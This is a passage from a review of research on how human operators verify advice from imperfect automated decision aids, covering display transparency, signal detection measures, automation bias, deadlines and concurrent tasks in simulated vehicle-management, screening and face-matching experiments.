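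This fits expected value quite well. Explaining the Recommender's calculation adds little when one capability decides the choice, and saves more work when two matter equally and three factors affect them. In the first experiment, participants rated each mission's difficulty immediately before choosing a display, which may have prompted them to choose based on difficulty. The answers in the second experiment, where nobody gave such ratings, make this less likely to explain the whole pattern.

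Choosing the display themselves did not help participants tell right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of right recommendations when they could choose, compared with 88% when the computer assigned the low-transparency display and 92% when it assigned the fuller one. Neither sensitivity nor the correct rejection rate differed reliably between the three conditions. Having a choice did not improve sensitivity in the second experiment either. Participants reported a higher workload after the missions with a choice in the first experiment, but not in the second, which measured workload after every mission.

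The 39% and 43% measure how often participants opened the fuller display, which may differ from how often they verified the advice. A participant could verify the advice from the map without opening the display, or open it and look only at the green outline around the better bar. Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to conclude that people opened it too seldom. Participants opened it more on hard missions, where mistakes were probably more common anyway, so comparing accuracy with and without it would be misleading. The researchers mention an earlier vehicle experiment in which participants requested the extra information on 68% of trials. Those participants decided faster than others who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate.

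### Risk and the price of checking

Higher stakes should make checking more worthwhile, because the gain from checking, before subtracting C, is proportional to L. At 75% reliability, raising L from 10 to 20 increases that gain from 1.625 to 3.25, so a check with C = 2 becomes worth making. But participants in the first 2025 experiment chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

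An earlier experiment found that risk did affect participants' behavior. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, also had participants assign vehicles to missions with the help of imperfect advice, and also varied risk through payment. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but using it incurred a penalty. When the risk was high, they verified more often, were more likely to reject wrong advice, and reported a higher workload.

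The formula offers one way to reconcile the two results, though it seems unlikely. Raising L changes what an operator should do only if it lifts the gain above the cost. A larger loss would therefore have made no difference if the fuller display was clearly worth opening on hard missions and clearly not worth opening on easy ones. That would require very few missions to be near the borderline, and people would then probably have differed less in how often they chose the display.

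In the 2025 experiment, risk had no reliable effect on participants' accuracy or decision times, so these measurements do not suggest that participants responded to high risk by studying the map more carefully without asking for the fuller display. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of payment as Loft and colleagues, so they do not think the risk was too small to notice.

Differences between the measures may explain more. Participants who used the calculator were verifying the advice, whereas those who opened the fuller display were asking for help and may or may not have gone on to verify it. The calculator also cost money, and having to decide whether a check was worth paying for may have made participants think more about the consequences of a mistake. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by offering the same check with and without a price.

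Loft and colleagues also found that participants with a more transparent display used the calculator less and were no more accurate. Perhaps the display let them check the advice with less effort, or perhaps it reassured them that they didn't need to check. The calculator counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Economy, effort or bias

An operator who skips a check may have judged correctly that it was not worth doing. They may also have wanted to avoid the effort, or have let the software's answer replace their own thinking. The evidence so far offers some support for each explanation, and the same behaviour often fits more than one.

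Participants seldom chose the extra help, but this is more likely to have been a sensible saving of effort than the low rates alone suggest. A beginner who is right 83% of the time gains little by redoing the work of software that is right 80% of the time. Participants asked for help mainly where they thought they needed it, and in Loft and colleagues' experiment they paid for more checks when mistakes were expensive. Tatasciore and colleagues expect people to choose the fuller display more often when the automation is less reliable, as the formula also implies, but they have not tested this.

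In the 2025 experiments, however, no other vehicle was waiting, so skipping verification saved mainly the effort of reading the display and some of the 24 or 30 seconds available. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore explain the low verification rates partly by people's preference for spending as little mental effort as possible. Saving effort may be reasonable for a student in a session of two and a half hours, but an organisation that employs an operator would see it differently, because it bears the loss when the operator sends the wrong boat. The operator and the organisation can thus disagree about C without either miscalculating.

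Automation bias is a stronger claim. It means using a decision aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in a definition that Tatasciore and colleagues quote. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They linked both automation bias and complacency to attention.

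A tendency to agree with the software does not prove automation bias. In the first 2025 experiment, average response bias moved further towards agreement, from −0.30 with the low-transparency display to −0.48 with the fuller one. But for someone with a sensitivity of 2, when 80% of the advice is right and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best response bias is about −0.69. So participants averaging −0.48 may have been agreeing too little.

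People fall short of the optimum even in tasks much simpler than vehicle management. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a doctoral thesis from Flinders University in Australia, participants made perceptual judgements with help from an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two more accurate aids improved performance more, but participants came closest to the best performance their aid allowed when using the least accurate one. An aid that is right only 60% of the time adds so little that people lose little by using it badly, so this result does not mean that they used it more skilfully. With the better aids, participants missed much of the available benefit, even though they had no other vehicles to supervise.

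Some of that waste comes from trusting the automation too little. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) notes that people often make the combined decisions less accurate than the automation alone, because they fail to recognise good advice. In the formula, this happens when rf is larger than (1 − r)d, which may be true even of operators who check diligently.

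Patton's own three experiments looked at a related choice, whether to use automation at all. People used it more when they trusted it more and when they had less confidence in themselves. Trust and self-confidence are the subjective counterparts of r and a in the simplified formula, where the gain from working alone depends on a − r. Objective difficulty had little influence. Changing the workload of a simulated warehouse task did not affect use, and in a task of detecting hostile ships, use differed only between the easiest and hardest of four levels. Perceived workload did affect use in the last experiment. If decisions about verifying follow the same pattern, operators will respond to what they believe about the software, themselves and their workload, so their choices can be consistent with expected value but still be wrong because those beliefs are mistaken.

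Recommendations may also change how carefully people look at other information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants extra information about the vehicles, with or without a recommendation. The results suggested that people studied the information more closely when they had no recommendation. This could be automation bias, but expected value also implies it, because extra information adds less when people already have a fairly reliable recommendation. However, the extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, the opposite of what Gegoff and colleagues had predicted.

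Separating these explanations would require an experiment that records each check, sets the penalty for checking and measures how accurately each participant works without advice. The researcher could then compare how often each participant checked with how often they should have. Loft and colleagues came closest, with a calculator that carried a penalty for use and left a record of each use. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes, or hiding the information so that participants have to uncover each item. If people still accepted advice unchecked when a check was accurate, carried little penalty and was likely to change their decision, their behavior could no longer be explained as a sensible choice to avoid the penalty.

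## Showing operators the reasoning behind the advice

A display of the software's reasoning lets operators compare numbers instead of redoing the calculation. This should lower C, the cost of a check, and may raise d, the chance that the check catches wrong advice. But if the display looks thorough, operators may decide they don't need to check. In the vehicle task, a fuller display has mostly helped people accept right advice and has done little to help them reject wrong advice.

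### Three levels of information

Tatasciore and colleagues based their displays on the Situation-Awareness Agent-Based Transparency (SAT) model, which military researchers often use. It divides information about automation into three levels:

- Level 1 is the automation's goals and what it proposes to do.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the proposal.
- Level 3 is what the automation expects to happen if the operator follows the proposal, and how uncertain that is.

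For example, software that recommends a boat might show that it is looking for the fastest vehicle (Level 1), that a storm will slow the aircraft (Level 2) and that the boat should arrive in 32 minutes (Level 3). A display does not have to include every level. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposal and its expected result.

The Australian experiments used three main displays:

| Transparency | What the operator sees | SAT levels, roughly |
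|---|---|---|
| Low | A table with larger rows for more important capabilities | 1 |
| Medium | The table, plus bars with the final score of each vehicle on each capability | 1 and 2 |
| High | The bars, plus a symbol for each factor the software included, the amount it added or subtracted, and usually a green outline around the better bar | 1, 2 and 3 |

The 2024 experiment compared low with high transparency. These displays differ in many ways, so the results cannot show which part of the fuller display helped. Comparing medium with high transparency is more specific, because both displays show the final scores but only the high-transparency display shows how the software calculated them.

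### How one error spreads through the display

In the earlier example mission, the Recommender adds 10 minutes to the aircraft's time instead of 14. An operator who notices the mismatch between the graph and the map can correct the time from 30 to 34 minutes, see that the ground vehicle is faster at 32, and choose Plan B. A mission has at most three relevant factors, so a full check takes at most three such comparisons, plus some thought about whether an error changes the answer.

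If the Recommender had missed the factor completely, the graph would show no symbol and a time of 20 minutes. The aircraft would then appear to be 12 minutes faster than the ground vehicle instead of two, so the larger error would make the advice look better. The error would also be easier to overlook, because an operator who checks each symbol on the graph against the map would find that they all match. To catch the omission, the operator has to start from the map and check that each factor appears on the graph.

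With either error, the aircraft's time gets a green outline on the graph and the label "better" in the table, and the aircraft becomes Plan A. An operator who doesn't look at the map may take these as separate reasons to send the aircraft, although they all come from the same mistake. The mistake is harder to find on the low-transparency display, but that display also shows less apparent support for the wrong recommendation.

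### Results with one task and no added load

In the 2024 experiment, 64 of the 131 participants worked without confidence information. Each did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency, and the order varied between people.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .85 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .72 | .73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
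| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Every difference in the table is statistically reliable except the one in correct rejections. (A summary table in the paper gives the hit rates for the two displays the other way round, apparently by mistake, since the text and the detailed results agree with the figures here.)

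The share of correct choices follows from the hit rate, the correct rejection rate and the Recommender's reliability of 75%:

low transparency: .75 × .85 + .25 × .72 ≈ .82

high transparency: .75 × .91 + .25 × .73 ≈ .87

Accepting every recommendation would have given 75% accuracy, so participants were more accurate than the Recommender with both displays. But the same 64 people had chosen correctly on about 84% of their practice missions without any advice, close to the average of about 83% for all 131 participants. With low transparency, the advice does not seem to have made them more accurate, although they decided about two seconds sooner. This comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions and people were still learning the task. They would probably have done better without advice later in the session, so the advice probably helped even less than these figures suggest.

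Nearly all the improvement from the fuller display came from missions where the advice was right. Per 100 missions, participants made about 4.5 more correct choices by accepting right advice and only about 0.25 more by rejecting wrong advice. The chance of rejecting right advice (f in the earlier formula) fell from .15 to .09, while the chance of rejecting wrong advice (d) hardly changed.

A person who ignored the Recommender and had the practice accuracy of 84% would accept about 84% of right recommendations and reject about 84% of wrong ones. With low transparency, participants accepted 85% of the right ones but rejected only 72% of the wrong ones. So the right advice seems to have corrected few of their mistakes, while the wrong advice sometimes led them away from answers they could have found alone. Some of the shortfall may be due to the missions, because wrong advice appeared only where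 a factor was large enough to change the answer, and these missions may have been harder than average. With high transparency, right advice corrected more of their mistakes, but wrong advice misled them about as often as before.

### Why better discrimination did not catch more errors

Participants told right advice from wrong better with the fuller display, as the higher d′ shows, but they also became more willing to agree. These changes had opposite effects on correct rejections. The definitions of d′ and c give

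z(F) = −d′/2 − c

where F is the rate of misuse. If d′ had risen to 2.18 and c had stayed at −0.23, the correct rejection rate would have been about .81. With the actual c of −0.40, it is about .75, almost the same as the formula gives for low transparency. (The formula's rates differ slightly from the observed ones because the researchers averaged d′ and c across people.) The greater willingness to agree therefore cancelled nearly all the improvement in catching errors.

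By the same calculation, agreeing with the advice more often added about 1.9 hits and about 1.25 cases of misuse per 100 missions. This is a small improvement if accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, but a loss if accepting wrong advice is more than about one and a half times as harmful.

People reported trusting the Recommender more when they could see its reasoning, even though it made errors equally often with both displays. They may have trusted it too little without the reasoning or too much with it, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

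Individuals also differed widely around these averages. With high transparency, the standard deviation of the correct rejection rate was .22, compared with .08 for the hit rate. Each person saw 25 wrong recommendations per display, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about .09 in the correct rejection rate. Some people were therefore much better than others at rejecting wrong advice. The display may have helped people who compared it with the map and misled people who looked only at the graph, leaving the average the same.

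### Six experiments together

The 2024 results fit most of the group's other work. In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their experiments that compared low and high transparency, giving more weight to those with more precise results. High transparency improved hit rates and sensitivity but not correct rejection rates, and it made people more inclined to agree with the advice. It also led to faster correct decisions, lower workload and higher ratings of trust and usability. The researchers left one experiment out of the analysis of decision times because its deadlines controlled how long people had to decide.

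The two newest experiments in the pool, which also let people choose their display, gave weaker results than the four before them. Neither found a significant overall effect of the display on sensitivity. In the second, the test of all three conditions gave p = .07, but the confidence interval for the difference between high and low transparency excluded zero.

Practice may explain part of the difference. In the second experiment, the displays made no difference in the first block of 50 missions. In the third block, people using high transparency had higher hit rates and sensitivity and decided faster than people using low transparency. A different group of fewer than 30 people used each display, so these comparisons are only suggestive. The first experiment switched between low and high transparency from one mission to the next. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that this may have kept people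 from developing a consistent way of reading the fuller display. If so, a short trial could underestimate how much a display would help people who use it every day. But operators might also learn to skip the map as they become more familiar with the display, and experiments lasting a couple of hours are too short to rule that out.

Pooling the six experiments makes the average effect more certain for this task, but it cannot show how well the result would hold for other tasks or for professional operators. All six experiments came from one research group, and most of the participants were probably students.

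### More and less reliable advice

Transparency might matter more when advice is often wrong, because operators then have more reason to question it. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 193 participants in four groups. Each group had either medium or high transparency and a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable.

High transparency raised the average hit rate from .88 to .94 and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Hit rates were lower for the less reliable Recommender under medium transparency, but reliability did not significantly affect them under high transparency. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that high transparency prevented the extra disuse that unreliable advice tends to cause.

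Their stricter definition of a hit leaves some doubt about this conclusion, because someone who accepted the right plan but overlooked a harmless error in the information behind it did not score a hit. The researchers found the same pattern on 90 missions that were identical for both levels of reliability, so the mix of missions does not explain it. But part of the effect may be that high transparency made errors in the information easier to see, with little change in how often people accepted the plan.

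The results were less encouraging when the recommendations were wrong. With high transparency, participants correctly rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable Recommender and 65% from the more reliable one. With medium transparency, the rate for the more reliable Recommender was 67%, so the additional detail did not help. This may be because people check highly reliable advice less carefully, as the expected value of checking would predict. However, the evidence for the drop from 76% to 65% is fairly weak. The drop was significant in a planned comparison, apparently one-sided, but the overall test did not show that the effect of reliability depended on the display (p = .12). Participants with the more reliable Recommender also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations each, so one missed error changed a person's rate by at least eight percentage points.

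A lower correct rejection rate also doesn't necessarily mean more misuse overall, because the advice may be wrong less often. An operator who catches 65% of the errors in advice that is right 90% of the time will accept 3.5 wrong recommendations in 100. If the advice is right only 65% of the time, an operator who catches 76% of the errors will accept 8.4.

### Information with and without a recommendation

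The fuller display might work better without a recommendation, since people could use the information to reach their own decision. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving 142 students no, medium or high levels of extra information. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without. The order varied between students, which makes this a fairer comparison of aided and unaided decisions than the one with practice missions.

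Participants chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. With a recommendation, people given extra information were right 91% of the time, reliably more often than people not given it. Without a recommendation, people given extra information were right 86% of the time, which was not reliably better than having none. The benefit of extra information did not differ significantly between the two situations (p = .28), so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that information helps more when it comes with a recommendation, and no support to the idea that removing recommendations makes it more useful.

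The people with extra information also had to judge whether it was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but very small, at less than one mission in 60. It fits the idea that a recommendation makes people look less carefully. The percentages combine accurate and inaccurate displays, so they do not show what proportion of the inaccurate ones people missed.

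Medium information was the hardest to use. Across missions with and without recommendations, correct decisions took an average of 19.9 seconds with medium information, 15.7 with high information and 14.2 with none. Workload was also higher with medium than with high information (59 compared with 53 out of 100). A person who wants to check a final score without seeing how the software calculated it has to redo the calculation, so showing more can reduce the work. The comparison with no extra information is less clear, because only participants who received extra information had to judge its accuracy. They probably did some of that checking before choosing a vehicle, which would have slowed their decisions.

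### Contrary results and other kinds of work

A fuller display can also make decisions worse. In 2021, Adella Bhaskara and colleagues reported an experiment on managing several unmanned vehicles. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency made participants more inclined to agree with the automation, less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong. This experiment cannot be one of the six in the pooled analysis, because the four older ones all found higher sensitivity, so the positive average excludes its result.

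In a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara also noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome. She called for research into which kinds of information help an operator in a given situation, something that comparing "more" and "less" transparency cannot show.

Mercado and colleagues got a better result in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle using software that recommended a main plan and an alternative. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with each increase in transparency across three levels, while workload and response time did not increase. The software was wrong on three of the eight missions each participant did at each level, so it was less reliable than the Recommender in the 2024 experiment.

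The errors also had different causes. The software in Mercado and colleagues' experiment went wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intentions, whereas the Australian Recommender misread facts already on the map. An operator who knows something the software does not can use a display of its reasoning to see what it has left out. The fuller displays also warned about uncertainty in the surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, and these warnings may explain part of the benefit. Each person received only three wrong recommendations at each level, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well any individual caught errors.

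Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) studied transparency in a nuclear power plant simulator. Tatasciore and colleagues list the study among several of experts in realistic settings that generally supported transparency, but also draw cautions from it. Experts often supervise automation that is already acting and intervene if necessary, whereas the students in these experiments accepted or rejected one proposal at a time. Adding transparency to a whole work system may also change who does what and how a team works together, with unexpected effects on performance.

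A plant operator in that position may have no Plan A to check. According to Gegoff and colleagues, useful transparency for such work might mean showing when the automation changes mode or letting the operator follow its actions as they happen, neither of which the vehicle experiments tested.

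## Verifying against a deadline

An operator may have to send a boat before the tide turns, or choose one while somebody waits on the radio. Both situations leave too little time for checking, but for different reasons. A deadline limits the time for one decision, and any seconds left over have no other use. When there is a second task, the operator could spend every second, including the first, answering the radio instead of checking.

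In the gain formula, a second task raises C, the loss that a check causes elsewhere. A deadline alone leaves C close to zero until time runs out, but it can make the check less accurate, lowering d (wrong advice caught) and raising f (right advice rejected). An operator who faces only a deadline should therefore keep checking for as long as the check could still change the decision, while one with a second task should stop as soon as the next second would do more good elsewhere. Operators with several vehicles usually face both pressures, so an experiment has to separate them to show which one does the harm.

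### Three responses to a short limit

Suppose a full check takes 15 seconds and the operator has 10. The operator can make the same comparisons faster, make only some of them, or accept the advice without verifying it. An operator who attempts the full check anyway may run out of time before answering.

The table below starts from the operator in the earlier signal detection example, who receives advice that is right 75% of the time. The size of each change is invented.

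| Response | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Correct choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check, no deadline | .91 | .73 | 1.95 | −0.36 | 86.5 |
| Faster check, with more slips | .87 | .65 | 1.50 | −0.36 | 81.3 |
| Partial check that misses more errors | .91 | .50 | 1.34 | −0.67 | 80.8 |
| No check on 30% of missions | .94 | .51 | 1.56 | −0.75 | 83.1 |
| No answer on 10% of missions | .82 | .66 | 1.32 | −0.25 | 77.9 |

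If the operator could make every comparison faster without slips, only the decision time would change. Slips lower both hits and correct rejections, leaving c roughly unchanged. Accepting advice unchecked raises hits but lowers correct rejections, which moves c towards agreement. A partial check can produce a similar pattern, for instance when the operator compares the symbols on the graph with the map but doesn't search the map for factors the software missed. If the partial check is a rough recalculation that leaves something out, the operator will also reject some correct advice, which lowers hits too.

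A partial check is not always harmful. When one capability has a weighting of 80%, only the factors that affect it can change the answer, so a hurried operator can safely ignore the rest. With weightings of 45%, 45% and 10%, the operator can safely ignore fewer factors.

The rate of correct rejections falls in every row below the first, so we cannot tell from a drop in that rate how the operator responded. In the last row, counting missing answers as errors makes operators who were only slow look worse at judging advice.

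Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded how 45 participants searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Participants had to move a small window across each image to see it clearly. One group had 10 seconds per bag and the other had five. For half the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether there was a weapon.

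The group with five seconds searched faster, uncovering 14.7% of the image area per second compared with 11.3% for the other group. They uncovered about as much of the image as the other group when a bag contained a weapon, but stopped after seeing less when it did not. They were still less accurate (83.7% compared with 90.4%), and their sensitivity was lower (1.96 compared with 2.81).

The group with less time was also less inclined to report a weapon. Bias here means the tendency to report a weapon, not to agree with the aid. Participants knew that a late answer counted as "no weapon", so some of this difference may have come from running out of time.

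### Twelve seconds instead of 25

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants in the vehicle task either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

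Tatasciore and colleagues later reported that higher transparency in this experiment helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree and left their workload unchanged. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, add that participants detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds. Any of the responses in the table could explain this.

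Decision times from the group's later experiment suggest why 12 seconds may be too short. When participants in that experiment practised without advice, they took about 14 seconds on average to decide correctly. If individual averages roughly followed a normal curve, at least three-quarters of them needed more than 12 seconds for a typical mission. Among participants who received advice but no confidence information, about half still averaged more than 12 seconds with the low-transparency display, as did about a third with the high-transparency display.

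This comparison is only a guide, because the two experiments had different participants and people who had 25 seconds had little reason to hurry. Some of those who averaged 14 seconds could probably have finished in 12 without losing accuracy. But a person who averages 11 seconds will still need more than 12 on some of the harder missions.

In the later experiment, the fuller display shortened correct decisions by only about 1.25 seconds, which may be why its benefit was not greatest when time was short. Someone who needs 15 seconds for a mission would still be almost two seconds over the limit. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure also changes how people process a highly transparent display. A hurried participant might, for example, look at the green outlines and skip the map. To confirm this, researchers would need a record of what people checked, like the calculator counts in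 the experiment by Loft and colleagues.

The fuller display still improved accuracy overall, so the result is no reason to take it away from operators who are short of time. But designers should not expect it to make up for having less time.

A display might save more time if it put the evidence next to the reasoning. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 26 students recordings of missions in which several drones explained their actions, and 83% of the students could not understand or validate all the events that happened at once. The researchers then moved the relevant video frames into the box that explained each drone's decision, expecting users to validate events faster if they did not have to look elsewhere on the screen. In the vehicle task, the equivalent would be to print the map's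 14 minutes beside the Recommender's 10. This would not help with factors the software had missed, though.

### When it pays to rely on the aid

A deadline can make a person less accurate, but it does not usually affect the software's reliability. If a deadline cuts a beginner's accuracy from 83% to 70%, accepting all the advice of a Recommender that is right 75% of the time becomes better than working alone. Relying more on an aid under pressure can therefore be sensible, depending on how good the aid is and how much accuracy the person has lost.

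In a simulated search for targets, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people under time pressure followed a diagnostic aid more often, according to *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, which describes a later experiment with an aid that was 95% reliable. In the 2009 experiment, the extra reliance improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

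In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the aid was 85% accurate. People with 10 seconds were more accurate than the aid, so they had little reason to follow it more. People with five seconds were slightly less accurate and might have gained from following it, but the researchers found no sign that they relied on it more than the others did. Rieger and colleagues note that earlier experiments had used much tighter time limits, which may have forced participants to depend on the aid.

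A face-matching experiment with a much better aid had a clearer result. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

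| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 |

With the shortest viewing time, participants scored almost five percentage points lower when they answered alone, but only about two points lower after they had seen the advice. (The figures before advice are derived from the published averages.) They changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs after two seconds of viewing, compared with 14.8% after 10 seconds. Still, they would have scored 92.3% by always copying the system, so they relied on it too little at every viewing time, at least if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

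The experiment is weaker evidence on whether hurried people catch fewer of the system's errors. On the pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after 10. These differences, which would suggest more misuse under time pressure, were not statistically significant, and each person saw only two such errors at each viewing time. The photographs had also disappeared before the advice arrived, so participants could not verify it and could only weigh it against their memory and their confidence in their first answer. When the system was wrong, people who had said they were guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people who had been definite.

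In two luggage-screening experiments, Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect each image. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter time lowered performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time lowered performance only for people working without an aid. Deciding before seeing the advice may have helped protect the aided participants from the time limit. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

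The vehicle task normally shows the advice while people are still working out their answer, which is closer to the arrangement in which the aid gave no protection. So Tatasciore and Loft might have found a smaller effect of the deadline if participants had chosen a vehicle before seeing the recommendation, though results from luggage screening may not carry over to this task. Choosing first would require operators to do the whole calculation themselves, losing most of the time the advice was supposed to save.

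Stable accuracy can also hide a change in how much people check. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used a simulated medical search with letters as targets. According to Hua and colleagues, a highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure, but people with the aid searched the images less when they were in a hurry. They were therefore contributing less of their own judgement. If they stopped searching altogether, they would be as accurate as the aid and would catch none of its errors. This may be acceptable for choosing the faster of two vehicles, but not where an organisation employs the operator to catch rare and serious mistakes.

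Salatino and colleagues studied that more serious kind of decision with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators and had either 15 or four seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without advice from an AI system. They attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the moral dilemmas. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI advice on these percentages.

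Participants felt somewhat less responsible for their decisions under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 71 with four seconds and 73 with 15. Ratings also averaged 69 with AI advice and 75 without it. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that pressure may lead to overreliance. But that effect is averaged over decisions made with and without the AI, so people may simply feel less responsible when rushed. The share of scenarios in which participants attacked also does not show how often they accepted wrong advice.

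### Deadlines that operators can manage

Operators in the field rarely get exactly 12 seconds for every decision. They can hold a vehicle where it is, ask for more time, or hurry through an easy case to leave time for a hard one. If checking one mission takes eight seconds and checking the next takes 16, an operator with 24 seconds for both can finish, but one limited to 12 seconds for each can't finish the second. An experiment with a fixed limit may therefore overstate the harm that time pressure does in the field.

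But operators who can manage their own time may divide it badly. Hua and colleagues mention earlier research in which a limit on the total time for a set of decisions did more harm than a strict limit on each one. In the MIT air-defence experiment, some participants lost time by repeatedly asking headquarters for postponements.

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested a less rigid kind of time pressure. Their participants matched missiles to missions in a strike-planning task, and the timing requirements changed towards the end of the session. Under pressure, participants called on the automation significantly more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how participants solved problems. The number of requests does not show whether participants checked the automation's answers carefully or accepted them immediately.

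In some systems the limit is fixed, for example when software carries out its own proposal unless the operator overrules it in time. An operator who is still checking when time runs out has in effect accepted the advice. If the operator in the earlier table ran out of time on 10% of missions with such a system, the hit rate would rise from .91 to .92 and the correct rejection rate would fall from .73 to .66. Judging by these figures, the operator would seem more willing to agree, despite not having decided to accept any more of the advice.

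## Verifying while doing a second task

When a radio call interrupts a check, the operator spends time answering it and also has to remember that the map showed 14 minutes and which symbols they had not yet compared, or else start the check again. To help in this situation, a display has to be quick to check and easy to come back to.

### Adding a second task to the vehicle task

Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023), in *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?*, compared low and high transparency in the vehicle task, with and without a second task. The second task made participants use the advice less accurately, decide more slowly and report a higher workload.

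When participants had only the vehicle task, higher transparency improved their accuracy. When they had both tasks, higher transparency made them decide faster, report more trust and be more inclined to agree with the Recommender, but it did not bring the same gain in accuracy. The researchers concluded that people with a second task relied more on the automation when it was highly transparent.

Tatasciore and colleagues summarised the experiment somewhat differently in 2024, writing that transparency had improved sensitivity, mainly by raising the hit rate, and had not changed decision time, workload or trust. The two accounts are compatible if the later one describes averages over both conditions, because an effect on speed that appears only with a second task is half as large in that average and easier to miss.

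As with a single task, agreeing more often is not necessarily a mistake when most of the advice is right. Accuracy figures also leave out the time that faster decisions free for the second task. If the fuller display saves two seconds per mission, the operator gains 200 seconds for the radio over 100 missions. An operator who is equally accurate with both displays would then do better overall with the fuller one. To judge whether a display helps someone with two tasks, a researcher has to score both and decide how much each matters.

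### What it means that transparency did not offset the cost

Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) wrote that transparency "does not appear to mitigate the costs" of concurrent tasks for accuracy. This could mean that a more transparent display still helps, but a second task reduces accuracy as much as it does with a less transparent one. It could also mean that the more transparent display stops helping once there is a second task. The invented sensitivities below show the difference. In every row, the second task lowers sensitivity by 0.4 when transparency is low.

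| Possible result | One task, low transparency | One task, high transparency | Two tasks, low transparency | Two tasks, high transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The display offsets the cost | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| The display helps equally in both conditions | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| The display helps only without a second task | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The deadline experiment resembled the second row, because transparency improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. The 2023 experiment looks more like the third row. A designer would respond differently to the two results, because in the second row a busy operator still makes better decisions with the fuller display.

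However, finding a gain in one condition and no reliable gain in the other does not show that the gain has disappeared. For their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues calculated from their earlier results that they needed 73 people to have a 95% chance of detecting the usual effect of transparency, which they put at 0.43 standard deviations. If a second task halved that effect, an experiment would need about 280 people for the same chance. The true pattern in 2023 could therefore lie between the last two rows.

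The group also inferred that participants had not made the best use of the fuller display to verify the advice. This is plausible, but lower accuracy alone does not show it. Each check takes time or attention away from the second task, so even the best operator may check less and accept more wrong recommendations. To show that participants checked too little, the researchers would need to know how much each check reduced performance on the other task.

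### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

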